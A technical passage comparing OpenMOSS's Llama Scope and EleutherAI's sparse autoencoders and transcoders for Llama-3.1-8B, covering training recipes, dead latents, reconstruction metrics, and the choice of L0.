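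The number of tokens needed for convergence also grew with dictionary size in Gao and colleagues' experiments, in proportion to about $F^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $F^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. At those rates, the 32x dictionaries, which have four times as many latents as the 8x ones, would need 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens, but OpenMOSS trained them on only twice as many. If the same scaling holds for Llama, the 32x dictionaries stopped slightly further from convergence, so comparisons between the two widths may understate what the larger ones could do.

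### Dead latents

Llama Scope leaves out the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues use to revive dead latents. OpenMOSS reported that dead latents were rarely an issue with its recipe, except in the 32x dictionaries trained on attention outputs.

Members of the same team later found that the problem was more widespread. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, re-evaluated the published Llama Scope SAEs and showed that dead latents were common on the attention outputs of every layer and on the MLP outputs of the last two layers.

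Their explanation is that these activations do not use all 4,096 dimensions. To measure this, Wang and colleagues collected ten million activation vectors at each site and calculated the singular values $\sigma_k$, which describe how widely the vectors spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They then summarised the values in one number, the effective rank:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

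If the vectors spread equally along all 4,096 directions, every $p_k$ is 1/4,096 and the effective rank is 4,096. If they spread equally along only 1,000 directions, the effective rank is 1,000. The effective rank was about 60% of the full width for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

They also measured the effect on the language model by replacing the attention output in layer 15 with a version that kept only its main directions. Keeping 39% of the directions was enough to undo over 99% of the increase in prediction loss caused by removing the attention output entirely. The same recovery took 95% of the directions for the MLP output and 97% for the residual stream.

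Llama Scope's starting directions are random and spread evenly across the whole space, regardless of where the activations lie. On attention outputs, many of them lie largely outside the part of the space that the activations occupy. A latent with such a direction gets low scores on nearly every token, so the selection rule seldom keeps it, and it gets little or no training. Annealing K gives these latents more chances to be selected early in training, but the published dictionaries show that this was not enough.

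Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the starting weights. Before training, they projected each random decoder direction onto the main directions of the activations and copied the result into the encoder. The share of dead latents dropped sharply and reconstruction improved, and both results held over three random seeds. Changing the starting directions alone reduced the problem, which is good evidence that they cause much of it. They then trained much larger dictionaries, with a million latents, on Llama-3.1-8B's attention outputs. They combined the new starting weights with SparseAdam, an optimiser that changes only the weights of latents that were active in the batch, and the share of dead latents fell from 87% to under 1%. The Llama Scope dictionaries predate this fix.

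### Converting the trained dictionary

A newly trained dictionary is awkward to use because it requires activations scaled to an average length of 64, its decoder directions differ in length, and, under TopK, whether a latent is active depends on all the others. OpenMOSS removes these three properties afterward, without further training.

Write $n_i$ for the length of decoder direction $d_i$. During training, the dictionary reconstructs the scaled vector $a x$, so a reconstruction of $x$ itself has to be divided by $a$:

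$$\hat{x} = \frac{1}{a}\Big(\sum_i f_i\, d_i + b_{\text{dec}}\Big), \qquad f_i = \text{ReLU}(a\, e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Now define a new activation $g_i = f_i n_i / a$ and a new decoder direction $u_i = d_i / n_i$, which has length 1. Then

$$g_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(n_i\, e_i \cdot x + \frac{n_i b_i}{a}\Big), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i g_i\, u_i + \frac{b_{\text{dec}}}{a}$$

The scaling constant $a$ cancels out of the encoder's weights, which are only multiplied by $n_i$. The two offsets must still each be divided by $a$.

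As a one-dimensional check of the algebra, let $a = 10$, $x = 0.4$, $e = 0.5$, $b = -1$, $d = 2$ and $b_{\text{dec}} = 0.2$. The original dictionary receives $a x = 4$ and computes $f = 0.5 \times 4 - 1 = 1$. Its scaled reconstruction is $1 \times 2 + 0.2 = 2.2$, and dividing by 10 gives 0.22. The converted dictionary receives 0.4 and computes $g = 2 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 - 2 \times 1/10 = 0.2$. Its reconstruction is $0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22$, as before.

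After the conversion, a latent's activation is the length of the vector it adds, in the language model's units. An activation of 0.6 at layer 7 adds a vector about a tenth as long as the average residual stream there. The scaling must happen exactly once. If someone multiplies the model's activations by 10.8 before feeding them to a dictionary that already includes the factor, nearly every latent will have the wrong value.

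The last step replaces TopK with JumpReLU. TopK ranked latents by $s_i = f_i n_i$, which equals the new activation $g_i$ multiplied by the constant $a$, so ranking by $g_i$ gives the same order. OpenMOSS uses one threshold $\theta$ for the whole dictionary and keeps every latent with $g_i > \theta$, with $\theta$ set so that 50 latents are active per token on average. For L7R-32x, the threshold is about 0.17. Rajamanoharan and colleagues' JumpReLU dictionaries instead learn a separate threshold for each latent during training.

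A threshold allows some tokens to have more active latents than others. Suppose K = 2, and the positive activations are 5, 4, 3.5 and 0.2 on one token and 2, 0.9 and 0.4 on another. TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 2 and 0.9 on the second. A threshold of 1 also keeps four activations in total, but keeps 5, 4 and 3.5 on the first token and 2 on the second. If all the directions are perpendicular, the squared error from the dropped latents is 12.45 under TopK and 1.01 under the threshold.

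That example exaggerates the benefit, because real latents overlap and their weights were trained to work under TopK. OpenMOSS found that the switch made almost no difference to reconstruction. This result is more reliable than the one for the decoder-norm rule, because both versions use the same weights from a single training run.

The more practical advantage of a fixed threshold is that a researcher can follow a single latent by computing only that latent's score. Under TopK, following one latent in a 32x dictionary requires computing all 131,072 scores.

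OpenMOSS has since built this flexibility into training. Its current guide recommends BatchTopK over TopK for anyone who wants to set the sparsity directly. BatchTopK pools the scores across a batch and keeps the largest ones, 50 times the number of tokens if K is 50, so the number of active latents can vary from token to token. Whether a latent is active then depends on the other tokens in the batch. To avoid this when the dictionary is in use, the guide recommends converting it to JumpReLU as well, with a threshold equal to the average of the smallest positive activations.

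### What changes for transcoders

The 64 transcoders in the suite are trained the same way as the SAEs, with a few differences that arise because a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. In the script, only the output site changes. A transcoder has the same K, learning rate and token count as an SAE of the same width.

The input and output vectors usually have different average lengths, so each needs its own scaling constant, $a_{\text{in}}$ and $a_{\text{out}}$. They no longer cancel when the scaling is undone. Repeating the algebra above gives

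$$g_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\frac{a_{\text{in}}}{a_{\text{out}}}\, n_i\, e_i \cdot x + \frac{n_i b_i}{a_{\text{out}}}\Big), \qquad \hat{y} = \sum_i g_i\, u_i + \frac{b_{\text{dec}}}{a_{\text{out}}}$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted MLP output. With $a_{\text{in}} = a_{\text{out}}$, these are the SAE formulas again. The selection rule carries over directly, and $s_i$ now measures how much a latent adds to the MLP's output.

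The argument for an SAE's starting weights does not apply to a transcoder. An untrained transcoder whose encoder copied its decoder would return its input on average, but its target is the MLP's output, which is a different vector. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder therefore has to learn something about what the MLP does before it can reconstruct well.

### Repeating the recipe

OpenMOSS's script contains most of the settings needed to train a matching dictionary, for example at a width the suite lacks, and takes the width, site and layer as inputs. As of October 2025, however, the script called a training program that was no longer among the repository's examples, and the repository's front page warned that its examples were outdated. Anyone repeating the run could still use the settings but would have to write the code around them or adapt the team's newer software.

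## How do EleutherAI's dictionaries differ?

EleutherAI and OpenMOSS both started from the TopK method of Gao and colleagues. OpenMOSS trained 256 dictionaries on 0.8 or 1.6 billion tokens each, while EleutherAI trained only six for Llama-3.1-8B, on about 8.5 billion tokens each. EleutherAI also published much less about its dictionaries.

### The sparsify library

EleutherAI trained its dictionaries with *sparsify*, an open-source library it started in May 2024. The library's guide, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, describes it as lean, with few options. It has no L1 penalty, and EleutherAI does not plan to add one because it considers TopK better in some respects and worse in none.

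The evidence for that is good for ordinary ReLU dictionaries. It is weaker for Gated SAEs, which also use an L1 penalty but compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. Gao and colleagues found that TopK and Gated SAEs were about equally good at 32,768 latents.

Many SAE libraries save activation vectors to disk and train from the saved copy, but EleutherAI's library, Sparsify, computes them during training and never stores them. At 16-bit precision, 8.5 billion vectors from one place in Llama-3.1-8B would fill about 70 terabytes, and EleutherAI trained on four places. But every new run has to compute the activations again, so trying ten learning rates one after another would require running Llama on 85 billion tokens.

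The library reduces the need for such trials by setting a default learning rate from the dictionary's width. It uses Gao and colleagues' $1/\sqrt{F}$ rule, so a 64x dictionary gets about 70% of the learning rate of a 32x one.

One pass through the language model can also supply activations for training several dictionaries. An example command in the guide trains 16 dictionaries, one for every second layer of Llama 3 8B, on a machine with eight GPUs. Each GPU handles two layers and needs at most 48 GB of memory. To stay within that limit, the command loads Llama at 8-bit precision, which makes the activations slightly less exact, and feeds each batch to the dictionaries in pieces.

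For dead latents, the library includes the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues call AuxK. An older copy of the guide, kept by the AI safety nonprofit FAR AI, lists it as implemented. AuxK trains only the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, and has a small weight in the loss:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2, \qquad e = x - \hat{x}$$

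Here $\hat{e}$ is the dead latents' prediction of the error $e$. According to Gao and colleagues, the term adds only about 10% to the computation needed for training. EleutherAI does not say in its model cards whether the Llama runs used it.

### More text and more active latents

EleutherAI's published configuration file for the 32x dictionary at layer 29 sets K to 128, compared with 50 in Llama Scope. A larger K generally improves reconstruction but gives researchers more latents to read on each token.

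Because EleutherAI used a larger K and trained for longer, the average latent in its 32x dictionaries is active on about 8.3 million training tokens (8.5 billion × 128 / 131,072), compared with about 610,000 in Llama Scope's 32x dictionaries. This could affect the dictionaries' quality. In one of Gao and colleagues' experiments, dictionaries with 65,536 latents needed roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens to converge, depending on the learning rate. Those experiments used OpenAI's models, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that EleutherAI trained closer to convergence than OpenMOSS did.

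The same file fixes every decoder direction at length 1. Gao and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries don't need this but benefit slightly from it. Fixing the length also makes it unnecessary to account for decoder norms when selecting features, as OpenMOSS does.

| | Llama Scope | EleutherAI 32x | EleutherAI 64x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | SlimPajama, 0.8 or 1.6 billion tokens | RedPajama v2, about 8.5 billion tokens | RedPajama v2, about 8.5 billion tokens |
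| Latents | 32,768 or 131,072 | 131,072 | 262,144 |
| K in training | 50, lowered from 4,096 | 128 | Not on card |
| Sites | 128 (four at each of 32 layers) | 2 (MLP outputs) | 4 (residual stream and MLP outputs) |
| Normalisation | Inputs scaled to an average length of 64; decoder lengths free during training | Decoder directions of length 1; no input scaling listed | Not on card |
| Dead latents | No extra loss; starting weights and K-annealing | AuxK available; use not documented | AuxK available; use not documented |
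| Documentation | Technical report, training script, configurations | Short card, configuration files | Short card |

### The Multi-TopK loss

The right K depends on the task. A small K makes latents easier to read by hand because each token has fewer of them, while a larger K gives a more accurate reconstruction to put back into the language model. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for how reconstruction error depends on K and dictionary width in GPT-4. For a dictionary with 262,144 latents, it gives an error of about 40% of the variance at K = 32, 31% at K = 128 and 25% at K = 512. The values for Llama will differ, but the trade-off is the same.

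With plain TopK, a researcher who wanted all three settings would have to train three dictionaries, and each 64x dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B has more than two billion weights. With Multi-TopK, one is enough. Gao and colleagues' example of the loss is

$$L_{\text{Multi}} = L(K) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,L(4K), \qquad L(k) = \lVert x - \hat{x}_k \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{x}_k$ is the reconstruction from the $k$ largest latents. If K is 128, the encoder scores every latent once, and the decoder then reconstructs the vector twice, from the top 128 latents and from the top 512. EleutherAI's card links to this paper for the loss but does not list the values it used.

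The toy dictionary from the first section shows what goes wrong when a user raises K on a plain TopK dictionary. The activation was (3.1, 3.9, 2.0), and the encoder gave A a score of 4.98, B 2.00 and C 0.26. If training used K = 2, C never entered the reconstruction on tokens like this one, so training did not correct its score. If a user then sets K to 3, C adds a vector that A and B have already accounted for, and the error rises.

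| Latents kept | Squared error, original encoder | Squared error, corrected encoder for C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (A) | 4.020 | 4.020 |
| 2 (A, B) | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 3 (A, B, C) | 0.052 | 0.015 |

The last column shows the intended effect of Multi-TopK. The loss also includes the error at the larger K, so C's encoder can learn to respond only to the part of the input that A and B don't reconstruct. Here, changing its weights from (0.6, 0, −0.8) to (0.384, −0.288, 0) would lower C's score to 0.067, and the third latent would then improve the reconstruction.

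The correction makes the encoder worse in another case. If the activation were C's direction alone, at strength 1, the new encoder would give C a score of only 0.23, lower than its false score of 0.36 for A. Training has to balance the two cases. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that Multi-TopK dictionaries do slightly worse at K itself than dictionaries trained for that K alone.

In their experiments on real activations, the error of a plain TopK dictionary fell when they raised K slightly above its training value, but rose substantially when they raised it further. The harm to the language model's predictions was milder. With the Multi-TopK loss, every increase in K improved the reconstruction.

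Gao and colleagues also replaced TopK with a fixed threshold after training, as OpenMOSS did for Llama Scope. For plain TopK dictionaries, the threshold did as well as TopK when the average number of active latents was below the training K, and worse above it. If the same holds for Llama, a user can raise a Llama Scope threshold to see fewer latents per token, but lowering it to see many more than 50 will probably make the reconstruction worse. For Multi-TopK dictionaries, the threshold and TopK performed almost identically across the whole range.

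### Transcoders and skip transcoders

By January 2025, EleutherAI had turned to transcoders. In sparsify, a user can train one by adding a single option to the command for an SAE. The group also proposed a variant, the skip transcoder:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The new term, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, is the direct linear path. For Llama 3.2 1B, $W_{\text{skip}}$ adds about 4 million weights to the 537 million in the encoder and decoder of a transcoder with 131,072 latents.

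The skip path frees latents to represent effects that appear only on some tokens. Suppose an MLP always returns half of its input along ten directions and also has a few such effects. Latents cannot be negative, so a plain transcoder needs two for each of the ten directions, one for positive inputs and one for negative. One of each pair is active on every token, so if K is 32, ten of the 32 active latents only copy the input at half strength. A skip path can do this copying instead, which leaves all 32 for the rarer effects.

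*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares the latents of SAEs and transcoders trained on the same data and the same models, including Llama 3.2 1B. The transcoder latents were significantly more interpretable, as measured by whether a language model's written description of a latent predicts where it is active. Skip transcoders had lower reconstruction error than plain transcoders and were just as interpretable.

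This comparison calls for caution, partly because a transcoder reads the MLP's input while an SAE trained on the MLP's output reads that output, and the input may be easier to interpret. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found a small difference of this kind between EleutherAI's own SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. The median score on one test was 0.81 for the residual-stream SAEs and 0.79 for the MLP-output SAEs. Comparing transcoders with SAEs trained on MLP inputs would show how much of the advantage comes from the transcoder itself.

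The scores also test only whether people can predict when a latent activates, while a transcoder is supposed to stand in for the MLP's computation. Its training rewards it only for matching the MLP's outputs, so it could compute them differently, match them on ordinary text, and then fail on unusual text. Arora and colleagues' work on subject-verb agreement raises a further doubt by suggesting that, for some behaviours, an explanation based on the MLP's own neurons is about as compact as one based on a dictionary.

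Skip transcoders have a problem of their own, which is that no latent describes what passes through the skip path. The path does not prevent a researcher from tracing circuits, because it is linear. Leave attention aside and treat the normalisation before each MLP as fixed. With skip transcoders in the layers between latent $i$ and a later latent $j$, numbered 1 to $m$, the direct effect $f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$ becomes

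$$f_i \; e_j \cdot (I + W_{\text{skip},m}) \cdots (I + W_{\text{skip},1})\, d_i$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which stands for the part of the signal that stays in the residual stream unchanged. Everything after $f_i$ still comes from the weights alone. But the formula now combines many routes. With three layers in between, there are eight, because the signal can take or bypass the skip path at each layer. A researcher can compute the total but cannot attach a readable label to each step along the way. The gain in reconstruction therefore comes partly from a component that the interpretability scores do not assess.

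EleutherAI has continued to release transcoders. *skip-transcoder-DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-65k* was trained on the MLPs of a small reasoning model, using text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. *Llama-3.2-1B-mntss-transcoder-no-skip-sp20* appears from its name to lack the skip path, but it has no model card, and its page doesn't explain "sp20".

### What the model cards leave out

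None of EleutherAI's cards for its Llama 3 and 3.1 dictionaries includes a table of reconstruction quality. The card for the 64x set gives the training text, the number of tokens and a command for loading a dictionary, but not explained variance, the rise in the language model's prediction loss or the share of dead latents. The 32x card is just as brief. For the unfinished Llama 3 8B dictionaries, EleutherAI reports 7,000 training steps but not the batch size, so a reader cannot work out how much text they were trained on.

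The missing K is an odd gap for the 64x set, because its main attraction is that users can vary K. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues give a rough idea of the value when they write that fewer than 60 latents were active per token in the dictionaries they studied, which included the 64x set. That figure is only approximate, because their list of Gemma dictionaries includes averages as high as 73. Their appendix gives the width of the Llama dictionaries as 65,000 latents, while their results table gives 262,000. The table must be right, because 64 times 4,096 is 262,144.

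The cards also omit how training treated the start-of-text token. OpenMOSS excluded it. Paulo and colleagues discarded the token's activations when they interpreted Gemma dictionaries, because those dictionaries had not been trained on it, but they mention no such step for Llama. EleutherAI's training therefore probably included the token, though this is an inference.

Neuronpedia does not fill these gaps. Its page for the 64x residual-stream dictionary at layer 29, *29-eleuther_gp-res-262k*, shows only "No Configuration Found" where the training settings should be.

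Researchers who need a figure for reconstruction quality have to measure it themselves. They can run held-out text through Llama, replace the activations at the dictionary's site with its reconstruction, and measure how much the prediction loss changes for each K they might use. Sparsify does not do this. Version 1.3.0 has an experimental option to train a dictionary directly on the language model's prediction loss, but its guide still lists a similar test, comparing the model's predictions before and after the replacement, as a feature to add.

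## How much of the model do the dictionaries reconstruct?

OpenMOSS measured all 256 Llama Scope dictionaries on 50 million tokens kept out of training. At the three layers it examined most closely, the dictionaries reproduced roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the residual stream by OpenMOSS's measure, which is more generous than the usual one.

### Explained variance

OpenMOSS defines explained variance (EV) as

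$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

where $x$ is the activation vector and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. Statisticians usually divide instead by the variance, which is the average squared distance of $x$ from its mean.

The choice matters because the activation vectors at a site have a nonzero mean. A dictionary can reproduce this mean without using any latents, because the decoder's offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ adds the same vector on every token.

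Suppose the squared length of the vectors at some site averages 100, of which the mean accounts for 60 and variation from token to token accounts for 40. A dictionary with a squared error of 20 scores 1 − 20/100 = 0.80 by OpenMOSS's formula and 1 − 20/40 = 0.50 by the centred one. A dictionary that output only the mean, with no latents active, would score 0.60 by OpenMOSS's formula and 0 by the centred one.

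If $m$ is the mean's share of the squared length, the conversion is

$$\text{EV}_{\text{centred}} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{EV}}{1 - m}$$

An EV of 0.70 becomes 0.63 if $m$ is 0.2 and 0.40 if $m$ is 0.5, so Llama Scope's figures cannot be compared directly with those of other groups. The errors that Gao and colleagues estimated for GPT-4, for example, are shares of the variance. Comparing the two requires first measuring the mean at each Llama site.

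### The cost to the language model

The Delta LM loss measures how much the reconstruction errors worsen Llama's predictions. OpenMOSS runs text through the model, replaces the activations at one site with the dictionary's reconstruction, and runs the remaining layers on the result. The Delta LM loss is the resulting increase in prediction loss, which is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually came next.

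For L15R-32x, the 32x dictionary on the residual stream after layer 15, the loss rose by 0.162, compared with 0.090 on the instruct model. Since $e^{-0.162}$ is about 0.85, a rise of 0.162 means the model gave the actual next token about 15% less probability on average.

EV and Delta LM loss can disagree because an error of a given size raises the loss more if it lies in a direction that later layers use heavily. Circuit analysis often uses dictionaries at many layers at once, so errors from early layers feed into later ones. These figures do not measure that effect because OpenMOSS inserted only one dictionary at a time.

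### TopK against L1, and narrow against wide

OpenMOSS trained ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty as a baseline. On the residual stream after layers 7, 15 and 23, switching to TopK cut L0 from about 150 to 50, while explained variance and Delta LM loss stayed the same or improved. OpenMOSS attributes this to TopK removing weak activations without shrinking the others.

The L1 baseline may not have performed at its best, since OpenMOSS kept all other training settings the same and the two methods may work best with different ones. But the gap in L0 is threefold and agrees with Gao and colleagues' results.

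The 32x dictionaries also reconstructed more than the 8x ones at the same L0. This does not prove that they found more of the model's features, because a wider dictionary can lower its error by giving a common combination of features its own latent. OpenMOSS acknowledges this and gives one counterexample, a latent for Brexit in L15R-32x whose closest match in the 8x dictionary responds to historical movements in general.

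### Differences between layers and sites

Across the two widths and two training methods, EV was slightly higher at layer 23 (about 0.68 to 0.76) than at layer 7 (about 0.64 to 0.71). But Delta LM loss also rose with depth. It was about 0.09 to 0.21 at layer 7, 0.16 to 0.28 at layer 15, and 0.30 to 0.54 at layer 23. An increase of 0.30 lowers the probability of the actual next token by about a quarter. The loss probably rises with depth because fewer layers remain to dampen the reconstruction errors.

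OpenMOSS also plotted the results for every layer and site. The table gives the approximate range of the scales on those plots for the 8x dictionaries. The ranges include the L1 baselines, so they are wider than they would be for the TopK results alone.

| Site | EV | Delta LM loss |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.05 to 2 |
| Attention output | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| MLP output | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.02 to 0.2 |
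| Transcoder | 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.02 to 0.3 |

OpenMOSS concludes that residual-stream dictionaries generally do better than the others on L0, explained variance (EV) and Delta LM loss. The Delta LM loss figures seem to conflict with this, because they are far higher for the residual stream than for attention outputs. L0 does not distinguish the TopK dictionaries, because OpenMOSS set it to about 50 at every site. EV is the remaining metric, and its formula favors any site where the mean is a large part of the activation vector.

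Raw Delta LM loss is not a fair way to compare sites. Replacing the residual stream after layer 15 replaces everything the model has computed about a token so far, while replacing an attention output directly replaces only one of 64 additions to the stream. A fairer measure compares the increase in loss with the increase from deleting the site's output. If deleting an attention output raised the loss by 0.05 and replacing it with the dictionary's reconstruction raised it by 0.01, the dictionary would have recovered 80% of the loss. Wang and colleagues used this measure when they studied how many directions attention outputs need, but OpenMOSS did not report it for Llama Scope.

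The residual stream may be easier to reconstruct than attention or MLP outputs, and OpenMOSS suspects this would be because several layers build some features together. Each attention or MLP output would then hold only a fragment of such a feature, which would be hard to distinguish from noise when a dictionary is trained on that output alone.

Transcoders have the widest range of explained variance (EV). Beyond reconstruction, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that most of the transcoder latents involved in addition at layer 18 closely matched single MLP neurons.

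### How many latents are in use

During training, OpenMOSS tracked how often each latent was active. It aimed for about 10% of latents to stay inactive over 100,000 tokens, with a somewhat higher share in wide dictionaries. It also aimed for fewer than 2% of latents to be active on more than a tenth of tokens, because such frequently active latents are usually hard to interpret.

These dictionaries automatically meet the 2% limit. The activation frequencies of all the latents add up to L0, so with an L0 of 50, fewer than 500 latents can be active on more than a tenth of tokens. Five hundred latents are about 1.5% of an 8x dictionary and 0.4% of a 32x one.

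The 10% target depends on a test of only 100,000 tokens. A latent that activates on one token in a million has about a 90% chance of not activating during that test, although it may track a real but rare subject. Wang and colleagues use the same ten-million-token test as Gao and colleagues.

They also trained their own TopK dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B, without Llama Scope's annealing of K, to see how the share of dead latents depends on the site and on K. The table gives the shares for dictionaries with 32,768 latents.

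| Site | K = 32 | K = 64 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Dead latents were much more common on attention outputs at every setting, and a larger K reduced them almost everywhere. At layer 15, many latents were dead even on the residual stream when K was small. In OpenMOSS's annealed dictionary for the same location, almost every latent was active at least once per million tokens. Annealing therefore seems to keep latents active in the residual-stream dictionaries, where K = 50 might otherwise leave a noticeable share dead.

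### Why attention outputs are difficult

The architecture partly explains the low effective rank of attention outputs. Each of the 32 heads writes a vector with at most 128 independent dimensions, so together they could fill the 4,096-dimensional space only if no two wrote in overlapping directions. In practice they do overlap. Wang and colleagues found that the matrix that maps the heads' results into the residual stream reduces the effective rank further. They saw the same pattern in GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen3.

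OpenMOSS announced the low-rank explanation in August 2025, ten months after releasing Llama Scope, according to *Llamascopium*, the page for its renamed training library. The team called its remedy, the change of starting weights described earlier, Active Subspace Initialization.

The table compares it with plain TopK and with AuxK, the extra loss term for reviving dead latents. All three dictionaries have 32,768 latents and K = 50, and all reconstruct the attention output of layer 15. The figures are averages over three random seeds.

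| Method | Dead latents | Normalised squared error | Delta LM loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | 16,144 (49%) | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| AuxK | 55 (0.2%) | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| Active Subspace Initialization | 4 (0.01%) | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

The share of dead latents varies between experiments. Plain TopK left 37% dead at K = 60 in this one, compared with 55% at K = 64 in the experiment above. The advantage of the new starting weights is better supported, since it also held in a test with 15 seeds per method.

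Nearly doubling the number of working latents reduced the error by only 5%. Raising K from 50 to 80 with plain TopK reduced it by 17%, although 19% of the latents were still dead. Dead latents waste memory and computation more than they harm reconstruction, and reviving them does not guarantee a better dictionary. In very large dictionaries, AuxK left fewer dead latents than the new starting weights did but had a higher error, so many of the latents it revived contributed little.

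The new method failed when Wang and colleagues tried it on dictionaries whose K starts high and is lowered during training, as in the Llama Scope recipe. They had seen a similar problem with JumpReLU dictionaries, where a long early phase with thousands of active latents let the directions drift back out of the useful part of the space. For that case, they suggest training first on activations reduced to their main directions, then returning to the full space once L0 is low.

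They also leave open exactly how low rank leads to dead latents. One contributing cause may be the optimiser, which keeps a running average of each weight's past changes. If a latent is inactive for a while, this average goes stale and can push the latent's weights far off course when it next activates. SparseAdam prevents this by leaving a latent's average unchanged while the latent is inactive.

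Wang and colleagues found that initializing units in the matching subspaces also reduced dead units in Lorsa, OpenMOSS's sparse replacement for attention layers.

### Is 50 the right number of latents?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that a dictionary trained below it learns the wrong directions. If they are right, choosing L0 is not just a matter of preference between readability and reconstruction.

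Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on artificial activations made from known features, so they could check each learned direction against the true one. One test had five features in a 20-dimensional space, with two active at a time on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. With L0 set to 2, the dictionary learned all five features correctly. They then started a dictionary at the correct solution and trained it with L0 at 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each mixed in some of the first feature's direction. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, the latents mixed in a negative amount of it.

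This kind of mixing can lower squared error. In an example from their proof, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of tokens, features 1 and 2 occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the remaining 20%. Each feature has strength 1 when it occurs, and the dictionary can use only one latent per token. The table compares a latent that points exactly along feature 1 with one that mixes the two features in a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4.

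| Tokens | Error, correct latent | Error, mixed latent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 alone (40%) | 0 | 0.308 |
| Both features (40%) | 1 | 0.077 |
| Neither (20%) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.400 | 0.154 |

The mixed latent reconstructs feature 1 incorrectly whenever that feature occurs alone, but its average error is less than half as large. If the dictionary could use two latents per token, it could represent both features exactly, and mixing them would not reduce the error.

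A larger test had 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary built from the true features. When L0 was too high, at 18, training still found many correct latents, but when L0 was too low, every latent was affected.

This makes the usual way of ranking dictionaries less reliable, including in OpenMOSS's comparisons above. If L0 is below the correct value, the dictionary with the higher EV may mix features more. For instance, mixing may partly explain the wider dictionaries' advantage at L0 = 50.

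The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used two indirect measures. The first was the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions, which rises when a common feature is mixed into many latents. The second was sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can recognise a property of the text from only a few latents, on more than 100 tasks. They trained dictionaries with 32,768 latents at a range of L0 values on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using BatchTopK and 500 million tokens for each dictionary. In both models, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200, and sparse probing worked best near that value.

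Llama Scope's 8x dictionaries have the same width but an L0 of 50, a quarter of that. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the correct L0 to rise with width, so the 32x dictionaries, also trained at 50, should be further off. Annealing K from a high value, as Llama Scope does, does not solve this. In the artificial data, a dictionary whose L0 started too high still learned the right features when L0 came down to the correct value. But if 50 is too low, training will favour mixed latents once K reaches it.

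An L0 of 200 may not be the right target for Llama-3.1-8B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test that model or plain TopK, although they expect TopK to behave like BatchTopK. They examined only a few layers of each model they did test. In Gemma 2 2B, the similarity curve is nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so they recommend using it to rule out values that are clearly too low, not to find an exact optimum. They also found signs that when all latents share one threshold, as in Llama Scope, the same L0 can be too low for some latents and too high for others.

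Fifty active latents per layer are also easier to read than 200. A researcher tracing one token through 32 layers would have 1,600 to consider instead of 6,400.

A K of 50 is probably too low if each latent should represent one feature. EleutherAI's K of 128 is closer to the range that worked best in the smaller models. Lowering Llama Scope's threshold would not fix the problem, because it would activate more latents without changing the directions learned at K = 50. Users also cannot use the similarity test to check whether 50 is too low, because the test compares dictionaries trained at different L0 values and Llama Scope has only one dictionary for each site and width.

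## Are the features interpretable, and would a second run find the same ones?

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well even if its latents are uninterpretable, so OpenMOSS tested 768 latents from three layers. GPT-4o read the texts on which each latent was most active, described the latent and gave it a score from 1 to 5. About 10% of the latents were uninterpretable. The TopK dictionaries did not differ significantly from the L1 baselines, so reducing the active latents per token from about 150 to 50 did not make individual latents harder to interpret.

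If the sample was random, the 10% figure is accurate to about two percentage points. A bigger source of doubt is that GPT-4o judged only the strongest activations. A latent may respond strongly to one subject and weakly to several others, and GPT-4o would still rate it as interpretable.

### EleutherAI's pipeline

EleutherAI built a pipeline that also covers weaker activations and described a first version in July 2024. Paulo and colleagues later ran an improved version on several sets of dictionaries, including the 64x ones for Llama-3.1-8B.

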